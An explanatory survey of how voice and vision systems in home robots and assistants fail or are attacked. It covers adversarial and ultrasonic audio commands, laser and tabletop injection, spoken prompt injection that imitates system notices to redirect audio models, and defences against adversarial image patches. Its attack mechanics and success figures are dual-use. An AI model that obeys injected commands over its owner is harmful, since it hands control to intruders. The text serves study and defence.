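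Silence in a recording can increase errors more for some accents than for others. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted a silent gap a quarter as long as the recording at a random point, Whisper small made 4.2 times as many errors on African accents but hardly more on Canadian ones. The errors on African accents increased because the model began to output words that no one had said. With longer gaps, the imbalance almost returned to its original level, so the effect is inconsistent. It could still matter to someone who pauses to find a word.

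### From wrong words to failed commands

If each word has the same independent chance *w* of being wrong, the chance of a perfect transcript of *n* words is

(1 − *w*)ⁿ

At Qwen3-ASR's word error rates on Fair-Speech, a five-word command would be transcribed perfectly 87% of the time for white speakers and 64% of the time for Black speakers, if errors on each word were independent. This calculation overstates the number of faulty commands because errors tend to cluster and many are harmless. Still, a gap of under 6 points per word can become a much larger gap per command.

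Soria and colleagues sorted Siri's mistakes by their effect on meaning. Major errors, such as "helpful" for "harmful", made up 15% of the mistakes for standard American English and 60% for Bosnian-accented English. Siri also made more mistakes overall with the Bosnian speakers.

Better transcription would not prevent every failure. Ray and colleagues examined 48 failed calls on tasks that most of the assistants had completed under clean conditions but not under realistic ones. The first error was in transcription in 16 calls and in the assistant's reasoning in another 16. The assistants often got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them out, so asking people to spell a word may not solve the problem.

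People may change how they speak or give up after repeated failures. In Scientific American's *Speech Recognition Tech Is Yet Another Example of Bias*, the writer says she had to adapt her speech to these systems and stopped using Siri as a result. This is one person's account, but the tests above suggest that some natural adjustments could make misunderstandings more likely. The end-to-end assistants in *VoiceBench* did much worse when speech was slower than half its normal speed, and pausing between words creates the kind of gap that led Whisper small to invent text. If a maker trains its recogniser on customers' recordings, people who give up also stop contributing examples of the speech it most needs.

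## Can sounds be designed to make a voice system hear a false command?

Noise and accents cause errors by accident, but people can also design sounds to cause them. It is easier to stop a system from recognizing its owner's command than to make it hear a particular command that the owner never gave.

Attackers have four routes to these aims:

| Route | What a person in the room hears | What the attacker can cause |
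|---|---|---|
| Plain speech from a loudspeaker | The command | A chosen command |
| Altered audio | Noise, music or different words | A chosen command |
| Sound above human hearing | Little or nothing | A chosen command |
| Sound that blocks recognition | Noise, or speech that seems normal | Errors only |

### Plain speech from a loudspeaker

The simplest attack is to record or synthesise a command and play it near the robot, for example through a phone or a video call. The attacker needs no knowledge of the speech recogniser. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) explains that replayed and synthetic voices generally survive playback through the air better than small, precisely computed changes to a recording, because they depend on the broad shape of the speech rather than tiny details of the sound wave. Anyone in the room can hear the command,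 though the attack may go unnoticed if nobody is there.

A robot that obeys only its owner's voice is harder to fool in this way, but the check on the speaker can also be fooled. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) altered recordings so that systems that check a speaker's identity would accept the wrong person. The attacks still succeeded at least 33.5% of the time when a loudspeaker played the recordings and a microphone picked them up. These attacks change who seems to be speaking but not the words, so an attacker could combine one with any command.

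### Audio that people and machines hear differently

*Hidden Voice Commands*, by Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), described commands that people could hear but not understand. In 2018, Carlini and Wagner made small changes to an ordinary recording so that a recogniser, given the recording as a file, transcribed it as a sentence they had chosen. CommanderSong, from the same year, hid commands in songs. The survey by Li and colleagues lists it as a physical, white-box attack.

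The calculation resembles the one for a printed patch, with sound samples in place of pixels. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, adds an alteration Δ to a recording *x* and looks for the Δ that minimises

*L*(Δ) = *L*_text(*x* + Δ) + *λ* · *f*(Δ)

The first term, *L*_text, is small when the recogniser is likely to write the attacker's text. Wav2Vec, the public recogniser in this study, cuts audio into short slices and gives each one a symbol or a blank. It then merges repeated symbols and drops the blanks. If the symbols were letters and there were three slices, five sequences would produce "on": o-o-n, o-n-n, blank-o-n, o-blank-n and o-n-blank. *L*_text is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all such sequences, so the attacker doesn't have to decide in advance which slice should carry which sound.

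The second term limits what a person can hear:

*f*(Δ) = ‖ max(0, *F*(Δ) − *M*) ‖

*F*(Δ) is the strength of the alteration at each frequency and moment, and *M* is the level below which the original recording should mask it. A loud tone hides weaker tones of similar pitch, so *M* is high around loud sounds. The alteration adds no penalty as long as it stays below *M*. If it exceeds *M* at only two points, by 3 units and 4 units, the penalty is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The weight *λ* sets how much going unnoticed matters relative to producing the intended text.

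The sound also has to work when a loudspeaker plays it in a room and a microphone picks it up. Protopopov applied expectation over transformation to sound. He simulated more than 700 rooms, with the walls, loudspeaker and microphone in different positions, and required one alteration to work in all of them. He also simulated the limited frequency range of the devices and shifted the recording randomly in time.

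He then played each finished recording ten times through a portable loudspeaker to a laptop's microphone. A play counted as a success only if the transcript matched the attacker's text exactly. The word error rates below measure how far the transcripts were from the attacker's text, so a low rate means the attack worked well.

| Simulated during the calculation | Exact matches without the audibility penalty | Exact matches with it | Word error rate without it | Word error rate with it |
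|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices, rooms and time shifts | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 44% | 9% |
| Rooms and time shifts | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 45% | 20% |
| Devices and rooms | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 83% | 24% |
| Devices and time shifts | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 86% | 87% |

The room simulation mattered most. Without it, the recogniser wrote almost nothing that the attacker wanted.

Whenever Protopopov simulated the rooms, attacks made with the penalty worked better, although he had expected less noticeable attacks to work less often. But the penalty also lengthened the calculation, from 1 hour to 11.5 hours in the full version. His program raised the penalty only after the recording had produced the right text in every simulated room, and then had to succeed in every room again under the stricter limit. The extra computing may therefore explain the improvement just as well as the masking does. To separate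 the two, he would have to give the version without a penalty the same computing time.

The study also did not produce an attack that would go unnoticed. The altered recordings still contained audible noise, and each further increase in the penalty took so much more work that he stopped well before the level he had planned. The attack succeeded in four of ten plays, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 74%. He had full access to the recogniser and used only one loudspeaker and one laptop. To attack a home robot with an unknown recogniser, an attacker would also need the alteration to work on a recogniser it was not designed for.

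### How a microphone makes ultrasound audible to a machine

An attacker can avoid choosing between an effective command and an inaudible one by using ultrasound, which is too high-pitched for people to hear. An ideal microphone would produce a voltage proportional to the sound pressure, but real microphone circuits add a small component proportional to the square of the pressure. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows how this squared component recovers a command hidden in the ultrasound.

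Let *v*(*t*) be the spoken command as a sound wave. The attacker uses it to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone with frequency *f*:

*s*(*t*) = (1 + *v*(*t*)) · cos(2π*ft*)

The microphone's output is approximately

*A* · *s*(*t*) + *B* · *s*(*t*)²

where *A* and *B* are constants of the circuit. Because cos²(*a*) = ½(1 + cos(2*a*)), the squared part equals

(*B*/2) · (1 + *v*(*t*))² · (1 + cos(4π*ft*))

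A filter in the microphone then removes everything far above the range of speech. That takes away the original ultrasound and the part at twice its frequency, and leaves

(*B*/2) · (1 + 2*v*(*t*) + *v*(*t*)²)

The 1 is a constant offset, which carries no sound. The middle part is the command. The last part distorts it, but only slightly if *v* is small: at *v* = 0.1, the command contributes 0.2 and the distortion 0.01. The recording therefore contains speech even though no audible speech needs to cross the room. Better speech recognition would not prevent this, because a better recogniser would also transcribe this speech more accurately.

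*DolphinAttack* (2017) used the effect against Siri, Google Now, Alexa and other assistants. Its demonstrations included starting a FaceTime call on an iPhone and manipulating an Audi's navigation system. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports high success rates more than three metres from an Android phone and more than two metres from an Amazon Echo. Reaching farther takes more power, and a powerful ultrasonic source begins to leak audible sound. According to *Light Commands* (2020), this leakage limited the range of such attacks to about 7.6 metres in open space, and windows and other barriers shortened it further.

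*Light Commands* used a laser instead of sound. The attackers varied the beam's brightness to match the sound wave of a spoken command, and the microphone it hit responded as if to sound. Chao Liu and colleagues put the attack's range at 110 metres, but note that it needs expensive equipment and a clear line of sight to the microphone. A robot that keeps moving and turning would be a difficult target.

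### Commands through a tabletop

Chao Liu and colleagues hid a small transmitter under a table and sent ultrasound through the tabletop to a phone lying on it. Objects on the table block much of the ultrasound sent through air but have little effect on vibrations in the tabletop.

However, the table distorts the signal. In a thin plate, the speed of these vibrations grows with the square root of their frequency, so parts of a command that set out together arrive at different times. Earlier attackers had ignored this effect. The team's system estimates the distance to the phone from the sound of somebody putting it down, then shapes the signal to cancel out the delays. It also imitates the owner's voice using about five seconds of recorded speech.

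The team tested six smartphones, two from Apple, two from Samsung, and one each from Huawei and Google. The median success rate was above 89.8% for activating the voice assistant and above 82.8% for getting it to carry out a command such as "turn on camera". SurfingAttack, an earlier method without the correction, had a median activation rate of at most 74%.

Several conditions weakened the attack:

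- **Distance.** Every command worked at distances of up to 55 centimetres. The distance at which half of them worked was between 113 centimetres on fibreboard and 158 on wood.
- **Thickness.** With the stronger of two signals, the success rate fell from 84% on a wooden board 10 millimetres thick to about 33% on one twice as thick.
- **Noise.** At 50 centimetres from an iPhone 13, the loudest background noise lowered the success rate from 100% to 82%.

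The conditions of the tests also favoured the attack. The team trained its system on recordings from the same table materials it used in the tests, and an attacker would need access to the furniture beforehand.

The method probably suits phones better than home robots. A phone's microphone lies almost against the table, while a robot's may be in its head, well above the floor and separated from it by wheels or joints that absorb vibration. A small robot that sits on a kitchen counter would be more like a phone. Chao Liu and colleagues did not test either kind of robot.

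### Spoiling recognition without choosing the words

Some attackers only want the transcript to be wrong. This gives them far more freedom, because almost any wrong text will do.

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, alter speech without adding noise to it. An encoder *E* turns a recording into vectors that describe its speech sounds, a program shifts these vectors by a small amount *δ*, and a voice synthesiser *V* turns them back into audio:

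*x′* = *V*(*E*(*x*) + *δ*)

The program chooses *δ* to make the correct transcript as unlikely as possible for Whisper small. In digital tests on English recordings, that recogniser's word error rate rose from 4.75% to 75.43%. Speech that went through the same synthesiser without the attack objective had an error rate of only 6.6%, so the computed shift caused most of the increase. The altered files also worked on recognisers that Liao and colleagues had not used to make them, with error rates of 53% for Whisper large, 42% for a version of Wav2Vec and 40% for HuBERT.

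Ten volunteers judged the original and altered recordings indistinguishable in 86% of pairs. When they transcribed the altered speech, their word error rate was 5.47%.

Liao and colleagues then played 100 English utterances from three speakers through a loudspeaker indoors and recorded them with smartphones.

| Recording played | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 7.45% |
| Altered | 78.23% |

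Playing the originals too was a good control because it showed that the loudspeaker and room caused few of the errors. The team kept the volume fixed and pointed the phone's microphone at the loudspeaker, but did not test other distances, rooms or background noise. They call the experiment preliminary. The rate in the room was close to the digital result for Whisper small, the model the team used to compute the attack. A recogniser the attacker had not studied might make fewer errors.

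This attack also starts from a finished recording, so it can't alter the words of someone speaking to a robot in the same room. It matters more for speech, such as a voice message, that reaches the robot through another device.

An attacker who wants to disturb live speech has to compute the interfering sound before the words are spoken. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) describe a program that transcribes the first one to four seconds of an utterance and uses a language model to predict the next words. It then generates three seconds of noise tailored to both the voice and the predicted words.

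On audiobook recordings, the noise raised the word error rate of a Wav2Vec model from 2.05% to 35.63%, about three times the errors caused by the best earlier method of this kind. The speech had a hundred times the power of the noise (a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels). In the *Oído* tests, ordinary kitchen noise ten times as powerful relative to the speech added only one percentage point to Whisper tiny's error rate. The recognisers differ, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much the design of the noise matters.

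Xie and colleagues added the noise digitally. They report that, in the tests with no delay between listening and playing, their program beat an attack with access to the whole recording. But the program has to listen for at least one second and then takes about 0.6 seconds to generate the noise, so a short command would be over before the noise began. "Stop" is safe from this method and "bring me the cup" may be too, but a long explanation of where to find the cup would be more exposed.

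Continuous loud noise can drown out any command without any need to predict speech, but it is obvious. A household could use the same effect to keep a robot from understanding a private conversation.

### Talking over the owner

Many older attacks assumed a quiet room where only the attacker's sound reaches the microphone. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, played commands while the user was speaking. An assistant that has just started listening to its owner needs no further wake word, and the owner's voice helps hide the attack.

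The experiment combined 200 pairs of a user's request and an attacker's command with ten ways of disguising the command, and tested eleven models that accept audio directly. The attacker's part often began with words imitating a system notice, such as "Task updated". The models could call simulated tools, and another language model helped judge the outcome. The table shows averages over the eleven models for six of the ten disguises.

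| Disguise of the attacker's command | Model followed the attacker | Model completed the user's request |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 76% |
| Ultrasound, as in *DolphinAttack* | 82% | 12% |
| Foreign language | 72% | 17% |
| Dialect | 56% | 28% |
| Changed speed | 42% | 27% |
| Inverted frequencies | 8% | 42% |
| Whispering | 6% | 23% |

The last row shows why the two aims need separate measurements. Whispered commands almost never took control, but the users' requests succeeded less than a third as often as they did without an attack. In at least 71% of these trials, the model did neither what the user wanted nor what the attacker wanted. Counting only failed requests would rank whispering among the more effective attacks.

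Models that understood speech better also tended to obey the attacker more. Gemini 3 Pro followed 69% of the attacker's commands on average, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed only 27%. But without an attack, Flash-Lite completed 42% of users' requests, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro, so Flash-Lite's resistance may be mostly a lack of ability. GPT-4o's ability to read well similarly made it more vulnerable when researchers showed it misleading signs.

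The figures in the table come from mixed audio files, so the 82% for ultrasound doesn't measure how well a real microphone would recover the command. In physical tests half a metre from the microphone, the average success rate was 69% with the attacker's loudspeaker facing the device and 28% at a right angle to it. Commands in a foreign language worked in 10 of 12 combinations of three models and four distances from two to five metres. Mingxiao Liu and colleagues rightly treat these as individual cases, since they are too few to show how success changes with distance.

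The team also attacked a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone, while 20 volunteers asked it for the weather and a travel route. The volunteers didn't know when or how the attacks would come. Ultrasonic commands succeeded about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed them. Distorted commands also worked well, but people often heard that something was wrong. When commands were disguised with dialects or similar methods, people might notice a voice without understanding the command. In one demonstration, the phone texted the attacker a link to the user's live location.

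All the volunteers came from the team's own laboratory, and they all made the same request. People who know they are in an experiment may listen more carefully than someone cooking dinner, so the attacks might be even less noticeable at home. But the attackers used a signal generator, an amplifier and a special loudspeaker close to the phone, which a visitor would struggle to hide.

### Spoken attacks on robots

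The devices in these experiments were phones, laptops and smart speakers. Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, used something closer to a robot, a simulated wheeled machine that a language model directs to zone A or zone B. In the speech part of the study, a synthesiser read out three instructions that first named zone A and then added wording meant to redirect the robot to zone B. Whisper transcribed each recording once, and the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash received each transcript 30 times. The robot went to zone B in 30, 30 and 29 of the 30 runs for each transcript, and the one failure was a response that arrived too late.

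One of the attack's instructions contained special formatting that a person cannot pronounce, and Whisper got 92% of its words wrong by the strict count. The transcript still contained "Execute, Zone B", and the model acted on those words. Speech recognition errors therefore offer little protection if the words that name the action are transcribed correctly.

The success rates of 97% to 100% are less solid than they look, because the model received the same text every time, so the 90 runs amount to three test sentences. Dorzhiev used audio files, with no loudspeaker, microphone or physical robot. The test shows that the model follows the latest spoken instruction, which would be right if an owner changed their mind and said "go to zone A, no, ignore that, go to zone B". Because the test had no second voice, it can't show whether the model would distinguish an intruder from its owner.

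Dorzhiev ran the spoken test only on DeepSeek, and other models might respond differently. When Dorzhiev gave five models the instructions as text, two ignored a plain request to disregard the earlier instruction but obeyed when the formatting imitated a message from the system. Whisper turned such formatting into commas and ordinary words, so those two models might be safer against speech than against text.

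Dorzhiev also mentions BadRobot, an earlier study that used spoken conversation to make robots with arms break their safety rules. The attacker in that study is the person talking to the robot, so the speech needs no disguise, unlike a hidden sound that overrides the owner.

It is still unclear how well altered audio, ultrasound or vibrations in furniture would work against a moving home robot. Mingxiao Liu and colleagues want tests on smart speakers and AI glasses before anybody generalises from their results, and a robot differs from a phone in more ways than those devices do. Its motors make noise near the microphones, its distance and angle to the attacker change, and several microphones together may pick up sound better from the owner's direction. But the squaring in a microphone circuit doesn't depend on the kind of machine, so a robot with similar microphones could have the same weakness.

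A false command succeeds only if the robot also carries it out. Suppose the command wakes the robot 90% of the time and reaches the planner intact 83% of the time, roughly the rates for the phones on the table, and the robot completes 80% of its movements, as the *VoiceGuard* arm did. If these chances are independent, the attack succeeds about 60% of the time (0.9 × 0.83 × 0.8). *VoiceGuard*'s fixed rules would not lower this figure for a complete and plausible request. The calculation also counts a dropped cup as a failed attack, although an attacker may want the robot to drop a cup of hot tea.

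## What protects a robot's vision against stickers and signs?

A defence against stickers has to work even when attackers know about it. If a robot blurs every noisy square in view, an attacker can account for the blurring and search for a pattern that still works. Researchers call this an adaptive attack. Such attacks defeated the earliest patch defences, so Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, set out to build a defence whose robustness could be proved.

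### Two rounds of masks

PatchCleanser is a certified defence for classifiers. A program covers part of the image with a blank square, called a mask. If the mask hides the whole sticker, the classifier usually gets the label right from the rest of the scene. The program doesn't know where the sticker is, so it tries a grid of overlapping positions. Two formulas set the grid:

*s* = ⌈(*n* − *p* + 1) / *k*⌉

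*m* = *p* + *s* − 1

Here *n* is the width of the image, *p* is the width of the largest sticker the designer expects, and *k* is the number of mask positions along each side. These values determine the step *s* between positions and the mask width *m*. For an image 224 pixels wide, a sticker 32 pixels wide (2% of the area) and six positions per side, the step is 33 pixels and the mask is 64 pixels wide. At least one of the 36 masks covers the sticker completely, wherever it is.

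Suppose a sticker makes the classifier label a cup as a toaster.

1. The program makes 36 copies of the image, each with one mask, and classifies them all. If the labels agree, it outputs that label and stops.
2. If they disagree, the program turns to each copy whose label is not the most common one. It leaves the first mask in place and adds each of the 36 masks in turn as a second.
3. If a copy keeps its label under every second mask, the program outputs that label.
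4. If no copy passes this test, the program outputs the most common label from the first round.

Perhaps 34 copies are labelled "toaster", one "kettle" and one "cup". The mask on the "cup" copy hides the whole sticker. Adding a second mask can't uncover it, so that copy stays "cup" under every second mask and the program outputs "cup". The "kettle" copy still shows some of the sticker. When one of the second masks hides it, the label changes to "cup" and the program rejects "kettle".

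The proof holds if the classifier labels the sticker-free image correctly under every pair of masks. The defence then can't return a wrong label. The first-round copies can't all agree on one, because one mask hides the sticker and that copy gets the right label. A wrong minority label can't pass the second round for the same reason. A wrong majority label can't be returned by default, because the copy with the sticker hidden would already have passed the second round with the right label.

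With 36 masks, the best version labelled 83.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, less than a point below the same classifier without the defence. For 62.1% of the photographs, it could guarantee that no sticker covering 2% of the image would change the answer, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier certified defence. On a collection with only ten categories, the guarantee held for 96.4% of the images, which is encouraging for a robot that handles a short list of objects.

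The guarantee can be checked on test images but not on the scene in front of a robot, because the check requires the correct label, which the robot doesn't have. The guarantee also depends on the expected size of the sticker. A sticker that fills 2% of the view at one metre fills 8% at half a metre, so a robot with masks designed for 2% loses the guarantee as it drives closer. When Xiang and colleagues designed the masks for stickers of 8%, the certified share fell to 46.1%. In a test on 500 images, the certified share was 63.2% for one sticker of 2% but 45.8% for two separate stickers of 1% each.

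Each image took 672 milliseconds on one graphics card. A version with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds, but its certified share was only 44.3%. *PatchCURE* (2023) extends the method by also applying the masks to a model's intermediate results, and *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends it to images with several labels. Movements are harder to certify this way. Two masked views of a cup may produce slightly different movements that would both pick it up, so a program can't just check whether the movements are identical.

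### Finding the patch and removing it

Purification methods look for the patch itself. They give up the proof, but they don't have to assume the patch's size. *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) relies on two properties that a patch should have whatever it looks like.

One is that a patch has little to do with its surroundings. Part of a tabletop gives some idea of what the next part looks like, but says little about a sticker lying there. PAD measures this as mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about one region from knowing its neighbour:

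*I*(*A*; *B*) = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A* | *B*)

*H*(*A*) is the uncertainty about region *A*, and *H*(*A* | *B*) is the uncertainty that remains once *B* is known. The other property is image quality. A pasted patch has usually been processed differently from the photograph around it, so recompressing the image changes the two by different amounts. PAD combines both measures into a map of suspicious areas and removes isolated specks. It then uses a public segmentation model, which outlines objects in an image, to find the patch's edges, and fills the patch with black.

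PAD needs no training and hardly affected detection in clean images. Against one large noise patch, it raised a detector's score for finding people from 4 to 96 out of 100. It did less well with patches that resemble ordinary pictures. It located all of the noise patches but only 31% of one such kind, and the detector's score rose only from 61 to 68. In photographs of printed patches, PAD reduced the attack success rate to 2.27%. Jing and colleagues expect the difference in image quality between patch and scene to be weaker in such photographs, because the camera records both together.

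The main experiments tested PAD against existing patches, not ones computed to evade it. An attacker could try to evade it with a pattern that continues the colours of the tablecloth. In a home, PAD might also mistake harmless objects for patches, since a postcard on the fridge also has little to do with what surrounds it.

*DIFFender* (Kang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) finds and repaints patches using a diffusion model, the same kind of image generator that DURA uses to disguise them. It adds noise to the image, then has the model clean the noisy image twice with different text prompts. The two results differ mainly at the patch. DIFFender averages these differences over three runs, marks the area where they are large, and has the model repaint it. A later paper on the method, *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024), shows that adding noise to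 the whole image and removing it isn't enough by itself, because moderate noise leaves the patch in place and strong noise destroys the structure of the scene.

Kang and colleagues did test adaptive attacks. The attacker knew the defence, approximated gradients for the steps that have none, and averaged over the random noise. The table shows how many of 512 photographs the Inception v3 classifier still labelled correctly after the attack. It had labelled all 512 correctly before. Jedi, another purification method, looks for areas with unusually disordered pixels.

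| Attack | No defence | JPEG compression | Jedi | DIFFender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 48.8% | 92.2% | 91.4% |
| Brown and colleagues' patch | 0% | 0.4% | 67.6% | 88.3% |
| Karmon and colleagues' patch | 8.2% | 15.2% | 20.3% | 71.9% |
| Realistic stickers in carefully chosen places | 39.8% | 13.3% | 47.7% | 53.5% |

Jedi's results show that a defense's success against one attack is a poor predictor of its success against another. DIFFender was more consistent, but it gained only 14 points against realistic stickers. It raised accuracy from 28.9% to 80.9% with stickers on ten kinds of real object, viewed straight on. A better adaptive attack might lower all of DIFFender's figures.

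The repainting takes several times as long as the search, so DIFFender does it only after finding a patch. It may also be a poor idea for a robot, since a generator fills the gap with something plausible and a gripper has to act on what is really there. When Kang and colleagues blacked out the area instead, accuracy under the first attack was still 84.0%. A robot could accept that small loss and treat the blacked-out area as unknown.

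### Training on attacked images

A maker can also change the model so that a patch has less effect. Xu and colleagues, who developed the EDPA attack on image encoders, retrain the encoder against their own patches. Their program alternates between improving the patch against the current encoder and adjusting the encoder to resist it. Each adjustment brings the encoder's vectors for an image with the patch closer to those the original encoder produces for the same image without it. The training also keeps the vectors for clean images close to their original values.

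The program trains on every intermediate version of the patch and regularly restarts the patch from random pixels, so that the encoder doesn't just learn to ignore one pattern. Xu and colleagues report that OpenVLA became more resistant to EDPA and to the earlier patches that directly target its movements.

Training on patches adds no delay once the robot is in use, but only the maker can do it, and it isn't guaranteed to work against kinds of patches that were left out of the training. Generally varied training images are not a substitute. In the persistence study described below, ordinary changes of colour and brightness gave no protection against patches, while training on patches helped considerably.

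### Making a model less responsive to text

A handwritten "cup" has none of the noise or odd texture that purification targets, so typographic attacks need other defences. Of two methods for CLIP, which compares images with phrases, one acts on the image side of the comparison and the other on the phrase side.

Defense-Prefix, from 2023, puts a trained artificial word before the object's name in the phrase that CLIP compares with the image, as in "a photo of a [prefix] cup", without changing CLIP's own parameters. Training the prefix on pictures with misleading words made the real object's name score higher and kept the results for ordinary pictures much the same. However, the image vector still contains the written word, and a chat model that takes its input from CLIP's image encoder gets no protection because it doesn't use the prefix.

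Dyslexify (2025) changes the image side. It finds the attention heads that cause the typographic effect and blocks their contribution to the whole-image vector, without retraining. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a clock had the vector (3, 0), and a note reading "taxi" changed it to (3, 4). If blocking the heads removed three quarters of the note's effect, the vector would be (3, 1). Its similarity would then be 0.95 to "clock" and 0.32 to "taxi", so the model would again choose "clock". A model that uses the vectors of individual tiles instead may still be affected by the word.

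Neither method provably protects against attacks or addresses physical prompt injection. Both also somewhat reduce the encoder's ability to use text, so a maker could use the less text-sensitive encoder to recognise objects and a separate program to read labels.

### Using the robot model's own attention

Most of these defences were designed for models that label images. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes one designed for vision-language-action models. The defence uses the robot model's own attention to find the patch and choose how to treat it, so it needs no retraining or second model.

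The program first looks for areas that attract steady attention. For each tile of the image, it divides the average attention over recent checks by how much the attention has fluctuated. A patch scores high, but so does the robot's gripper, so the program uses the joint angles and the camera's position to locate the arm in the image and discounts the attention there. This leaves up to five suspicious regions.

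It then tries nine treatments on each region, including grey paint, blur and filling the area from its surroundings. After each one, it runs the model again and calculates how much of its attention the region has lost:

*r* = (*m*₀ − *m*) / *m*₀

where *m*₀ is the region's share of attention before the treatment and *m* is its share afterwards. If the share falls from 40% to 10%, *r* is 0.75. A useful object would also lose attention under grey paint, so there is a further test: a different kind of treatment must leave the attention on the rest of the scene in a similar pattern. Among treatments that pass, the program favours those with a high *r* that also make the model more certain about its next movement. If none passes, it leaves the image alone.

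The chosen treatment normally stays for 20 steps. The program then repeats the full check and also reconsiders recent treatments.

Zhu and colleagues tested OpenVLA on 40 simulated tasks, with 80 runs for the clean scenes and 240 for each kind of patch.

| In view | Tasks completed without RECLAIM | With RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 68.8% | 67.5% |
| Plain grey square | 67.9% | 59.2% |
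| Patch with its pixels shuffled | 69.6% | 61.3% |
| Large-error patch | 0% | 52.9% |
| EDPA patch | 3.3% | 53.8% |
| UPA-RFAS patch | 0% | 54.6% |
| Wrong-direction patch | 8.8% | 38.3% |

Against the large-error patch, the arm completed 40.8% of its tasks with PAD and 47.9% with a simplified RECLAIM that could only fill regions from their surroundings. Much of the benefit may therefore come from finding the right region and using one good treatment. Finding the region is not enough by itself, since the arm completed only 7.1% of its tasks when the program painted every suspicious region grey without comparing treatments.

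RECLAIM also lowered the success rate by almost 9 points when there was no attack and only a harmless grey square was in view. Most of the loss was in the long tasks, where success fell from 53% to 28%. A household has many more harmless posters than adversarial patches, so this harm could outweigh the benefit. The defence also did little for NORA, a second robot model. NORA completed 37.1% of tasks under attack without RECLAIM and 40.1% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

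The average decision took 549 milliseconds, compared with 265 without a defence and 2,420 with PAD. But the average hides a long pause. Ordinary steps took 263 milliseconds, and each full check took 5.9 seconds. (PatchCleanser would be no quicker here: at OpenVLA's normal speed, a first round of 36 masks would take about 9.5 seconds if the model processed them one after another.)

Zhu and colleagues prepared the patches in advance and report no test against an attacker who knows about RECLAIM, so the 52.9% describes protection only against attackers who don't. An attacker who knows the defence could add a term to the calculation that keeps attention away from the patch or makes that attention fluctuate. The attacker could also put the patch somewhere else. All the test patches stayed at a fixed place in the background, whereas the mat that Liu and colleagues designed lies directly under the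 cup. There the arm overlaps the patch, and any treatment of the patch risks erasing part of the cup.

### What happens after the patch is gone

Removing a patch from the image doesn't move the arm back to where it would have been. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by showing EDPA patches to OpenVLA-OFT in both of its simulated camera views, removing them after a set time, and recording whether the arm could still finish its task.

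They counted time from when the patch first had a sustained effect on the arm's movements, beyond what a patch of random pixels would cause. To compare outcomes fairly, they saved the state of the simulation and gave each version of a run the same number of remaining steps. The standard save function left out details such as the gripper's last command, so they extended it until a restored run reproduced the original exactly.

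Any disturbance might make the arm fail more often, so the team ran three controls. One used the patch of random pixels. The other two had no patch but added errors to the arm's movements, equal in size to those the real patch had caused. In one, the errors changed direction at random, and in the other they stayed in the same direction. The table shows how many runs on the long tasks still succeeded after the disturbance ended.

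| Time after the first effect | EDPA patch | Errors in one direction | Errors in random directions | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 77.9% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| 0.4 seconds | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| 0.8 seconds | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| 2 seconds | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% |

After two seconds, the arm recovered in 36.2% of runs with the patch, compared with 87.0% and 89.9% in two controls with errors of the same size. Results on the "Goal" tasks were similar, at 39.3% against 85.4% and 93.3%. Undisturbed runs all succeeded, so the step limit alone didn't cause the failures. The computed pattern evidently steers the arm into positions that are unusually hard for the model to continue from, though Wu and colleagues don't know why. The patch's errors keep pointing in similar directions, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the arm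 usually recovered in the control whose errors had a constant direction.

"Recovered" here means that the arm finished the task within the remaining steps. No object left the workspace, and every failed run ended because the arm ran out of time, so a longer limit might have let some of them succeed. Extra time may help less in a real kitchen, where some mistakes, such as spilling tea, can't be undone. The study tested one kind of patch, pasted digitally into simulated images.

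The team also tested how delay affects a defence. Either 0.4 or 2 seconds after the patch first took effect, they switched to a version of the model trained on patches, leaving the patch in view. On the long tasks, the version trained on attacked images completed 48.7% of runs with the early switch and 21.8% with the late one, compared with 7.7% without a defence. Another version, trained on positions the arm had reached under attack, did no better, and the choice between these training methods mattered far less than the delay.

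This makes RECLAIM's long checks a serious problem. At 20 steps a second, the rate in Wu and colleagues' tests, the robot moves for one second between full checks. A patch that comes into view just after a check can therefore affect the robot for a second before the next full check begins. If the arm kept moving during that check, which takes 5.9 seconds, the patch could affect it for nearly seven seconds. A robot should stop its arm as soon as it detects a possible patch and work out the treatment while standing still. A quick, crude alarm that triggers a stop may be more useful than a precise repair several seconds later.

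### Checks outside the model

The robot's maker has to install the defences above, and none covers every kind of sticker. Other protections limit what the robot does with a wrong answer, whether a patch, a note or poor lighting caused it.

A second camera helps most if it sees the object from a side where the sticker is hidden, or if a different kind of model processes its images. If a sticker fools each of two cameras half the time, and the failures are independent, it fools both only a quarter of the time. That independence is doubtful when the same model processes both images. OpenVLA-OFT failed with the patch in both of its views, and Liu and colleagues' mat worked against robots with a fixed camera and a wrist camera.

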